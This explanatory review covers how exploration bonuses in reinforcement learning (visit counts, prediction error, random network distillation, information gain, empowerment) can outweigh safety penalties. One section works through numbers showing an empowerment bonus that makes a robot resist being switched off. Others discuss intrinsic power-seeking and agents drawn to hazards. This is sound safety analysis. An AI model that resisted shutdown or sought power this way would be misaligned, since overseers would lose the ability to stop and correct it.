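# Exploration Bonuses and Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning as Agents Grow More Capable

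## The task reward, the exploration bonus and the safety penalty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. When the agent acts, its surroundings, called the environment, change, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. Nobody gives the agent correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely and the others less likely. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

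A wheeled robot in a living room has to reach a charging dock in the far corner, and a vase stands on the floor along the way. The state is the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot is, which way it faces, and whether the vase is whole. An action is anything the robot can do next, such as rolling forward or turning. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In most current systems it is a neural network, and it may give a probability for each action instead of a single choice. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance, the problem is a Markov decision process.

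The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onwards, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the shorter route scores slightly better. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. If designers discount harm by the same rule, as they often do, a breakage a hundred steps away counts for only 37% as much as an immediate one.

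### Why designers pay for exploration

Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. This is a sparse reward. Until the robot reaches the dock by chance, every policy scores 0 and the learner has no signal to learn from.

The simplest way to explore is to mix in random actions, but this works badly when the agent needs a long sequence of correct moves. A robot that needs twenty correct moves in a row, with two choices each time, will get them by chance about once in a million attempts. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) explains that an action can be worth taking even when it brings no reward and no immediate information, because it leads somewhere from which the agent can learn more. Choosing at random does not favor such actions. It can also be unsafe, because the agent may choose the same unsafe action again and again, as Amin, Gomrokchi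 and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*.

So designers add an exploration bonus, also called an intrinsic reward. The agent earns it from its own experience and not from success at the task. The main families are these:

- Count-based bonuses are larger in states that the agent has visited less often.
- Prediction-error bonuses are larger where a learned model predicts the agent's observations badly.
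- Information-gain bonuses go to observations that reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data would remove (unlike the roll of a die).
- Empowerment bonuses go to states from which the agent's actions have more influence over what it will observe later.

An exploration bonus does not always help. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) observe in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that the usual way of adding one suffers from bias and slow coverage when the agent has few samples to learn from.

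### One reward made of three terms

If the designer also wants the vase to survive, the reward at each step becomes

r = r_task + β · bonus − λ · cost

The task reward, r_task, is 1 for reaching the dock. The bonus might be 1 the first time the agent enters a spot on the floor and less on each later visit. The cost measures harm, and here it is 1 at the step when the vase breaks and 0 otherwise. The weights β and λ set how much the bonus and the cost count. The last term, λ times the cost, is the safety penalty.

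With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each new spot adds 0.1 to the return and breaking the vase subtracts 0.5. Suppose six unvisited spots lie in a corner that the robot can reach only by knocking over the vase. Ignoring discounting, visiting all six adds 0.6, so the robot gains 0.1 overall by breaking the vase, even though the penalty is working exactly as written. The learner receives only the total, so 0.1 from novelty counts the same as 0.1 from the dock.

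### A budget in place of a price

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning, keeps cost separate from reward. Its release note explains why, using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can earn more than careful driving. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let training adjust the fine until the car meets it.

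The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost budget. For the robot, d = 0.001 would allow one broken vase per thousand runs on average (again without discounting). A common way to solve the problem is to treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training raises when cost runs over the budget and lowers when it does not. A designer who wants exploration as well can add the bonus to the reward side and leave the cost side alone.

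Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a budget on expected cost does not distinguish rare, severe harm from frequent, mild harm. A cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred uses as much of the budget as a cost of 1 in every run. They propose also measuring the longest stretch of consecutive unsafe steps. In their illustration, two paths have similar total cost, but one spends eight steps in a row inside the forbidden zone and the other only three.

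### Harm during training and harm by the finished policy

A robot can break vases both during training and after deployment. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls for keeping such damage within limits in both phases, but experiments often report it for only one. Eckel and colleagues note that benchmarks have usually compared finished policies by their reward and cost. To measure safety during training, OpenAI and others also report the cost rate, which is the agent's total cost divided by the number of steps it took.

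The two figures can differ, and exploration bonuses make this more likely. In the vase example, the bonuses for the spots behind the vase shrink as those spots become familiar. Once the six bonuses total less than 0.5, the path that spares the vase scores higher again, and the finished policy may be harmless. In that case, an evaluation at the end would find nothing wrong, even though the agent broke vases during training. Whether that matters depends on where training took place, since breaking vases in a simulator does no real damage.

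Some remedies accept this trade. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) loosens the cost limit early in training so that the agent can explore, then tightens it so that the agent meets the intended limit in the final stage. *DOPE* (2021) is much stricter and requires every policy that the agent uses while learning to satisfy the limit. This rests on a strong assumption, that the designer can give the agent a policy known to be safe before learning starts. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same requirement in the first algorithm to combine efficient learning with no violations. "No violations" means that expected cost stays under the limit, so the agent may still break a vase in a particular run.

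A safeguard used during training can also leave the robot unsafe afterwards. If someone grabs the robot whenever it nears the vase, they prevent it from breaking the vase during training. But unless the designer also penalizes those near misses, the robot will have no reason to avoid the vase once that person is gone.

### Three routes to erosion

The exploration bonus erodes the penalty when it increases harm even though the penalty itself stays the same. Measuring this requires two sets of training runs that differ only in β, which is zero in one set. Each set needs several random seeds because results in reinforcement learning vary a lot from run to run. The bonus may instead reduce breakages if it leads the robot to a clear path early.

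If harm does rise, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The bonus may add more reward for a harmful act than the penalty takes away, as with the six spots behind the vase. The agent has then learned correctly, because the harmful policy does score highest on the combined reward. A researcher could show this by checking that the harmful policy scores higher than the best safe one on the combined reward, and that raising λ alone reverses the order. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the nearest measurements, from agents trained on deliberately flawed rewards and scored on the intended ones. Four of the nine flawed rewards gave some concern too little weight. Only one of those four, which penalized lane changes too lightly in a traffic simulation, produced a policy that did badly on the intended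 reward. Giving a harm too little weight therefore risks a bad policy but doesn't always produce one. None of the nine rewards included an exploration bonus, so we can only infer that a bonus would have the same effect.

The learner may instead fail to find a good policy that the reward favours. In this case the weights are fine and the path around the vase scores higher, but training settles on something worse. An exploration bonus could plausibly contribute to this, because it changes as the agent gains experience, and so the reward the learner is optimising changes too. A safe policy that scores higher than the learned one under the same reward would be evidence of this failure. An engineer might write such a policy by hand, or the agent might have found it during training and not retained it.

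*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the best experience an agent generated in training with the average performance of the policy it learned. A large gap means that the agent found good behaviour but could not reproduce it, while a small gap in an agent that still performs badly means that it never found any. Across several environments, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy, and adding exploration bonuses or larger networks widened the gap. Part of the gap is luck, since the best of many attempts will beat the average wherever chance plays a role. Berseth also measured reward, not harm, so a wider gap shows that the agent reproduces less of the good behaviour it finds, but not whether it does more damage or only works more slowly.

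There is more direct evidence that safe learners miss good policies, though without an exploration bonus. Eckel and colleagues tested five standard safe-learning algorithms in a small world they built, where an agent should get as close as it can to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. The best permitted position lies in a known corridor. On the first level where an agent could physically enter the forbidden zone, one algorithm settled in the corridor within the cost limit. No algorithm did so on the two harder levels, where extra gaps in the zone create tempting dead ends.

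The remaining explanation is that the agent underestimates the cost in states it has rarely visited. Most safe-learning methods train a cost critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow from an action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared these predictions with the cost that actually followed, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for two well-known algorithms. The predictions were consistently too low in every environment shown. This happens because an agent trying to reduce cost chooses the action with the lowest estimate, and that estimate is often low by mistake. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so on average the agent expects a cost of 9. These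 errors then feed into the estimates for earlier states, making dangerous regions look safe.

That result establishes the bias but does not link it to rarely visited states, because Gao and colleagues did not sort the errors by number of visits. Estimates are probably noisier where the agent has little data, and a novelty bonus sends the agent to those places. An experiment that sorted the errors by visits, with and without a bonus, would settle whether this noise explains the bias. If it does, the error should be largest in the least visited states, and the bonus should increase the share of time the agent spends there.

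In a small enough environment, researchers could distinguish all three by scoring the learned policy and the best safe policy on the combined reward, using true costs, and then checking the critic. If the learned policy scores higher, the penalty is too low. If the safe policy scores higher and the critic's cost estimates are accurate, the learner has failed to find or keep the better policy. If the safe policy scores higher but those estimates are too low, the agent has been underestimating the danger. A real case may involve more than one of these problems.

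### What counts as capability

The distinction matters most when agents become more capable, meaning better at optimising the reward they receive. A more capable agent should more reliably find a policy that earns high reward, whether that policy is harmful or safe. Greater capability could therefore worsen harm caused by too small a penalty but correct harm caused by a failure to learn. This prediction follows from the definitions, and testing it requires a way to measure capability.

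Researchers cannot directly increase an agent's capability, so they vary things that ought to affect it. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, the number of training steps, how finely the agent could control its actions and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. They call size "only one proxy" and warn that larger models do not always make more capable agents. Berseth notes that performance in reinforcement learning often drops when researchers use larger networks.

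The measures also don't always increase together. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks generally earned more of the reward they were trained on. Finer control in the traffic simulation left that reward roughly constant but lowered the intended reward. By the definition above, finer control barely made the agent more capable, even though it made the agent's behavior worse.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their language models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that perplexity measures the model before reinforcement learning and does not depend on that later stage. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ widely in how well they pursue a bonus or avoid a penalty.

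## Rewards for novelty and surprise near hazards

An exploration bonus that shrinks slowly can outweigh a safety penalty for longer. The penalty for a given harm stays the same throughout training unless someone changes its weight. A bonus for novelty or surprise should fade as the agent revisits a place, but some bonuses fade faster than others, and some hardly fade at all.

### Counting visits

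The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one, the bonus is

bonus(s) = 1/√N(s)

and the designer multiplies it by the weight β. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, explain where the square root comes from. An estimate based on N samples has a margin of error that shrinks like 1/√N, so the bonus follows the agent's remaining uncertainty about what happens there.

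Now suppose that each visit to a harmful state brings a safety penalty of p. The nth visit changes the agent's reward by

β/√n − p

which is positive as long as n is below (β/p)². With β = 1 and p = 0.1, the visit pays until n reaches 100. With β = 0.5 it pays until n reaches 25, because halving the weight divides the limit by four. Doubling the penalty has the same effect.

This calculation compares single steps and assumes the agent's alternative earns zero reward. If the agent could earn 0.1 elsewhere in the same step, the limit would fall from 100 visits to (1/0.2)² = 25. If the harmful state leads to places the agent has never seen, such as the spots behind the vase, the bonuses there raise the limit. The limit also applies to each state separately, so a robot in a room with 50 fragile objects could gain net reward from up to 100 collisions with each one.

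*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes bonuses that reward states that are new within the current run, or episode. If the visit count restarts with every episode, the first visit to a state earns the full β each time. As long as β is larger than p, one harmful visit per episode will yield a net reward throughout training.

### Pseudo-counts for states that rarely repeat

A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would stay at one and the bonus would never shrink. Bellemare and colleagues get around this with a density model, which gives a probability to each possible observation. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to an observation x, and ρ′ the probability it gives to x after training on x once more. The pseudo-count is

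N̂(x) = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If observing x once more raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03, then N̂ = 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, as if the agent had seen x about twice. The probability of a familiar observation barely changes, so its pseudo-count is large. An observation can have a pseudo-count above zero even the first time the agent sees it, if it resembles earlier ones.

That resemblance affects how much harm the bonus can reward. If the density model treats all broken vases as much the same, breaking one lowers the bonus for breaking the next. If it distinguishes them by colour and background, breaking each new one earns close to the full bonus. Pseudo-counts can also be well below the true number of visits, as Bellemare and colleagues found in the Atari game *Freeway*. If the pseudo-count rose at a tenth of the true rate, it would take 1,000 real visits to reach the limit of 100.

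In real experiments, the weight β can be much smaller than 1. For Atari games, the same team used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for something entirely new and about 0.05 once the pseudo-count reaches one. With a penalty of 0.1, the bonus would outweigh the penalty only for about the first encounter. The bonus still made a large difference to exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with few rewards and many traps, the agent learned to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, while most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

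### Prediction error and randomness

A different way to detect novelty is to train a forward model, a network that predicts the next observation from the present one and the agent's action. The bonus is the model's squared error:

bonus = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the observation at time t, a_t is the action, f is the forward model, and φ turns a raw image into a shorter list of features. Places the agent knows well should be easy to predict, so the bonus there should be small.

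Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with this bonus as their only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents received no signal that a game had ended, so death was just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". They did avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. If dying had opened up a new level, the same bonus would presumably have encouraged it.

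Prediction error has a more serious problem when outcomes are random. Suppose a vase always falls to the left or to the right with equal probability, and the forward model has to predict the direction, coded as 0 for left and 1 for right. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, no matter how much data it has. With β = 1 and p = 0.1, every broken vase earns the robot a net 0.15, however many it has broken before. To prevent this, the designer has to raise p above 0.25, reduce β, or correct the bonus so that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

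Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that cannot stop watching static. Burda and colleagues built a version of it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents without a bonus never found the reward, while agents with the prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the team added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the reward consistently after much longer training.

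One version they tested had a partial defence against noise. It learned features by working out which action the agent had taken, so it tended to ignore things the agent could not affect, such as leaves moving outside a window. This did not solve the problem in the maze because the agent controlled the television. It probably wouldn't help with the vase either, since the robot's own action breaks it.

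### Random network distillation and dangerous objects

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed the thing to be predicted. Random network distillation, or RND, starts with a neural network g whose weights are random and never change. A second network, ĝ, learns to copy the output of g on the observations that the agent has collected. The bonus is the remaining error:

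bonus = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The copy is accurate for observations like those in the training data and inaccurate for unfamiliar ones. Since g always gives the same output for the same observation, each observation has one correct answer to learn, and the agent does not need to predict what happens next.

The difference mattered in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the researchers made the controls slightly unreliable by repeating the agent's previous action at random. An agent with a forward-model bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for a standard learner with no bonus and 8,152 for RND. However, RND may still treat a screen of fresh static as unfamiliar, and Hou and colleagues count it among the methods that need massive amounts of data before they can filter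 out noise reliably.

Experiments with RND also produced some of the clearest evidence that novelty bonuses can draw agents towards danger. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Four of the spikes they numbered came when the agent lost a life, and eight came when it narrowly escaped an enemy.

The team also found that once agents had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, many settled into playing with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that disappear. Agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*, another game. The researchers tentatively suggested that the bonus stays high because dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's past experience.

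That explanation is plausible, but Burda and colleagues did not test it. The set-up may also have contributed, because the agent's estimate of future bonuses continued past "game over", so dying did not cut off its exploration reward. They chose this because they argued that an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies may become too cautious to explore. Dying still stopped the agent from earning game points, but this mattered little once it had collected the points it knew how to get.

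These experiments had no harm penalty, so they show attraction to danger but not whether the bonus can erode a penalty's effect. The evidence is also qualitative, with no count of how often agents approached the skull with and without the bonus.

The skull behaviour fits an earlier warning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that exploring coherently over long periods could be more harmful than choosing actions at random. Jumping repeatedly over a moving skull takes practice, and an agent pressing random buttons would rarely manage it.

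### Four bonuses compared in MiniGrid

The choice of bonus also affects how well the agent learns its task. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four bonuses in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds made of rooms, doors and keys:

- State Count, which pays 1/√N for each state.
- The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which pays for the errors of a forward model that works on learned features.
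- Maximum Entropy, which pays the agent for keeping its choice of actions random.
- DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which pays for learning skills that a second network can tell apart.

They trained each agent for 40 million frames and averaged the results over five runs. DIAYN agents trained on the bonus alone for the first 25 million frames, while the other agents received the bonus and task reward together.

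When the agent received a compact description of the grid, State Count learned fastest in all four environments. In the hardest one, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with no reward until the end. State Count solved it and ICM learned it more slowly, while Maximum Entropy, DIAYN and a learner without a bonus struggled. DIAYN generally had the worst returns, even though it often explored the most widely.

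When the agent received colour images instead, State Count had to group them with a simple hashing method before counting them, and it did poorly in most environments. Maximum Entropy did slightly better because it does not depend on recognising states. With the other bonuses, agents failed at nearly every task and their actions stayed highly random throughout training. The (β/p)² limit assumes that the agent can recognise a state it has already visited, but these results suggest that it often can't do so from images.

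None of the four environments contained a hazard, so the comparison measured exploration and not safety, but its bonus weights can still be compared with a hypothetical hazard penalty. Kayal and colleagues used β = 0.005 for State Count, with a task reward of at most 1. A penalty of 0.1 would outweigh that bonus even on the first visit to a state, when the bonus is 0.005. An agent could still gain more than it lost by crossing a hazard to reach 21 unvisited states, which would together be worth 0.105, ignoring discounting.

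### An alarm that the agent chooses not to check

Even a perfect learner can pass up useful information if its bonus rewards variety or surprise. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, using an environment where an alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings.

At the start, the agent makes an irreversible choice to inspect the machine or play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and a display then goes dark. If it plays, it doesn't get this information, but the display stays lit and keeps producing digits and colours. The digits follow the agent's button presses and the colours are decided by coin flips. The agent knows this from the beginning, so it learns nothing from the display. It can hear the alarm in either case, but waiting cannot make up for skipping the inspection,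 because the alarm might still ring after any period of silence.

Each observation carries one of four labels, and the count bonus is higher for labels that have appeared less often. After an inspection, the agent sees little besides the label 0, because the dark display and the silent alarm both produce it. By the paper's formula, 100 observations after an inspection earn at most about 20 in total. An agent that plays sees a more even mix of labels and can earn about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the bonus is summed over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises it skips the inspection.

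Prediction-error bonuses also lead the agent to play, for every discount factor between 0 and 1. Both options start by showing the agent one of four labels that it considers equally likely, so the answer about the alarm is no more surprising than a random digit and colour. After that, the lit display produces one bit of surprise each time its colour changes at random, and the dark display produces none. A bonus for empowerment, which rewards control, leads to the same choice.

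These results describe the best policies for each reward, and no agent was trained, so a failure to learn cannot explain the skipped inspection. A more capable learner would skip it more reliably. The environment contains no harm or penalty, so it does not show erosion either. But if the inspection were a check for a gas leak, these bonuses would reward the agent for skipping it.

### Separating ignorance from noise

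Information-gain bonuses try to pay only for what the agent can still learn. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from an agent that considers several models of its environment plausible. Write H for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a prediction. The expected information gain of an action is

bonus = H(average of the models' predictions) − average of H(each model's prediction)

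The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which model was right. The difference is epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose an agent can toss two coins and knows that the first is fair. Its total uncertainty about a toss of that coin is one bit, every plausible model also has one bit of uncertainty, and the bonus is zero. The second coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent doesn't know which. Its total uncertainty is again one bit, but each plausible model has no uncertainty, so the bonus is one bit. After a single toss, the bonus falls to zero. A bonus for surprise would be the same for the first toss of either coin, and would continue on later tosses of the fair one.

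Engineers can train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. The networks should agree where data is plentiful, even if they agree that the outcome is random. Caron and colleagues prove that the information-gain bonus fades to zero as data accumulates, provided that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the true model. They also tested the bonus in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, with random noise added to the car's motion. The bonus fell towards zero, while prediction error levelled off above zero. In a version where the noise varied by location, a planning agent solved the task in 18 of 20 runs with the information-gain bonus and in 8 of 20 when its bonus was total uncertainty.

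Information gain also limits the total penalty the bonus can offset, because an agent cannot expect to gain more information than it was missing at the start. In the alarm environment that is two bits, so with β = 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per harmful observation, the bonus could offset the penalties for at most 20 such observations on average. This uses the same simplification as the count example. The limit is less reassuring in a large environment, where an agent may have millions of bits to learn.

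An information-gain bonus still has no term for harm. If the agent can only find out whether a floor will hold by stepping on it, the bonus rewards it for doing so. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) reports a similar result in a grid world with patches of slippery ice next to lava. The agent that sought information discovered the most states over 10,000 steps, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. Its reward consisted only of the bonus, so this is another case of attraction to danger with no safety penalty for the bonus to weaken.

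Estimates of information gain can also be high for noise that an agent can't learn from. Mantiuk and colleagues tested a second agent that learned its own model of the world from images. Its bonus measured how much each new observation changed the model's estimate of the current state. Random events change that estimate every time, even if the agent learns nothing lasting, so the agent became fixated on walls that moved at random.

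Another approach is to reward learning progress, the drop in a model's prediction error after an update. Pure noise should produce no progress and so no bonus. But the simplest version compares the error on a single observation before and after the update, and noise in that observation can look like progress. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that an agent with this bonus finished with an average model error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. Hou and colleagues replace the error before the update with a learned estimate of its average. They prove that under their assumptions the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing, and their agent explored noisy mazes better than the other agents they tested. They still call exploration with noise an open problem.

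How a bonus measures learning can also matter. Viteri and colleagues compare an action that reveals four unknown bits at once with another that reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain scores these at four bits and three, so the first earns more. A bonus for the total change in the agent's beliefs gives 1.875 for the single large change and 1 for each of the three small ones, a total of 3, so the agent earns more by learning less. Over any finite number of steps, information gain also gives a higher reward for inspecting the alarm. This advantage disappears only if the bonus is added up for ever without discounting, because an agent that keeps waiting will eventually hear any alarm that is going to ring.

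A bonus that fades faster would limit harm, but the agent may learn too little. If the bonus were β/n instead of β/√n, the agent in the first example would stop gaining from harmful visits after 10 instead of 100. Bellemare and colleagues show that, for their density models, information gain is never larger than one over the pseudo-count, so it fades at least this fast. They also cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus this small can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment, because the agent may stop exploring too soon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes the opposite danger, that an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventual optimal behaviour in any environment can expect to be destroyed or disabled where the environment makes that possible.

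## Rewards for control over the environment

A bonus for novelty should shrink as the agent learns, but a bonus for control can last as long as the agent keeps that control. The usual measure of control is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed in *Empowerment*. They treat the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions going in and its later observations coming out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information it can carry:

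E(s) = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing A in state s

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards. The mutual information, I(A; S′), is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′.

If the environment has no randomness, the action settles the outcome and no uncertainty remains. The mutual information is then largest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely. For k distinguishable outcomes, this gives

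E = log₂ k

Suppose a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. On open floor, one action can leave it in any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three squares, which gives 1.58 bits. With two actions on open floor it can reach 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits. If somebody switches the robot off, only one outcome is possible, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

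A robot that moves to a random square whichever action it chooses also has zero empowerment, but it would keep earning a prediction-error bonus.

The number of bits depends on what counts as an outcome. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats whole trajectories, rather than end points, as outcomes. By that definition, two moves on open floor give log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits, because each of the 25 possible pairs of actions produces a different sequence of squares.

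Empowerment also depends on what the agent could do, not what it does, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment – an Introduction*. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate this with a hiker on a mountain. At the top, the hiker can choose among many trails and so has high "potential" empowerment. "Effective" empowerment is the influence the hiker actually has, for example by taking different trails down. A bonus for potential empowerment rewards the hiker for reaching the top and staying there.

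### A bonus that outweighs a penalty for resisting shutdown

Suppose the robot has four distinguishable outcomes at every step, or 2 bits, and an empowerment bonus with weight β = 0.01 gives it 0.02 per step. With 1,000 steps to go, a person tries to switch it off. If the robot resists, it receives a one-off penalty of 5 and another 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 in bonuses, for a net gain of 15. If it complies, it receives nothing more. Resisting scores higher whenever more than 5/0.02 = 250 steps remain.

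Discounting reduces the later bonuses but not the penalty, which the robot pays at once. The bonuses are then worth

0.02 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Value of the bonuses | Net gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.995 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.999 | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 20 | 15 |

The bonus outweighs the penalty when the discount factor γ is above about 0.996. A designer who raises γ so that the robot plans further ahead could therefore give it a reason to resist shutdown without changing either.

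The bonus grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. A robot with 1,024 outcomes has 256 times as many as a robot with four, but earns only five times the bonus. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, its bonus still adds up to 100.

The designer could instead apply the penalty at every step that the robot stays on against orders. A penalty of 0.03 per step would outweigh the bonus at any horizon and discount factor, as long as the robot never has more than three bits of empowerment.

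A task reward of 0.02 per step would create the same incentive to resist, but that reward may stop when the job is done, while the empowerment bonus continues as long as the robot is on.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play it with empowerment as their only reward. The agents learned to dodge and kill enemies, since dying would end their control over the environment. They also collected wood, made tools and, early in training, built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. They unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration reward. Agents rewarded simply for staying alive learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting.

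A control bonus can therefore teach an agent to protect itself. The game had no off switch and no safety penalty, so the results don't show how large a penalty the agents would have accepted to keep going.

### Power-seeking for its own sake

A common argument is that capable agents will seek power as a means, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that agents may also seek power for its own sake. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many options and one with few, and both bring the same short-term reward. An agent that considers only this reward has no preference, but an agent with an empowerment bonus prefers the region with more options.

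That much follows from the definition of the bonus. Hayashi and Takahashi also make a larger claim, that an ideal learner ends up maximising empowerment simply by improving its policy. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI is a version that learns by predicting its own actions. As they write its objective, it includes a penalty for the gap between its current policy, ζ, and the optimal policy, π*. They then derive, in simplified form,

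variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between π* and ζ

Variational empowerment is an estimate of an agent's empowerment that cannot exceed the true value. As the agent learns, the gap between the two closes and the estimate rises, and researchers conclude that the agent is maximising empowerment.

This conclusion does not follow, because closing the gap between the estimate and the true value makes the estimate more accurate without changing the true value. Suppose an agent in a locked room can bring about two outcomes, so its true empowerment is 1 bit, but the estimate is 0.4 bits. As the gap closes, the estimate rises to 1 bit, but the agent can still bring about only two outcomes. A proof of power-seeking would have to show that the agent moves to states where its true empowerment is higher.

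The argument also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that computation is unlimited and that the agent can approximate its own empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge these assumptions and report no experiments. They add that designers can reduce the weight on empowerment over time until the task reward dominates. This would remove the motive to seek power for its own sake, but the agent would still have a motive to seek power as a means of earning the task reward.

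Even an explicit empowerment bonus may not lead to power in the everyday sense, because the result depends on which variables the designer includes. In one experiment in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables, including joint angles and positions, the ant walked to the centre, where it had the most room to move. When only the ball's position counted, the ant went to the ball. In the paper's Crafter tests, empowerment covered only the agent's inventory, partly because an agent rewarded for controlling its health might learn to lower it.

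If trivial variables count, the agent can earn the bonus by manipulating them, as the agent in Viteri and colleagues' alarm environment does by keeping its display lit. The measure can also miss control that matters. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticises it for leaving out non-local information about what an agent can control. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that in small, discrete environments, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward if the possible rewards favour no particular direction. They also prove that in continuous environments, a state can offer unlimited empowerment but almost no ability to adapt.

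### Low empowerment as a warning

A robot that has fallen over or wedged itself into a gap can do very little, so its empowerment is low, and this could serve as a warning. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes penalising moves into such states, so the designer would not have to define every kind of trap. Rifel plans to start with a balancing pendulum and then count collisions and recoveries as a robot arm moves objects around no-go zones. Rifel expects far fewer safety violations but reports no measurements.

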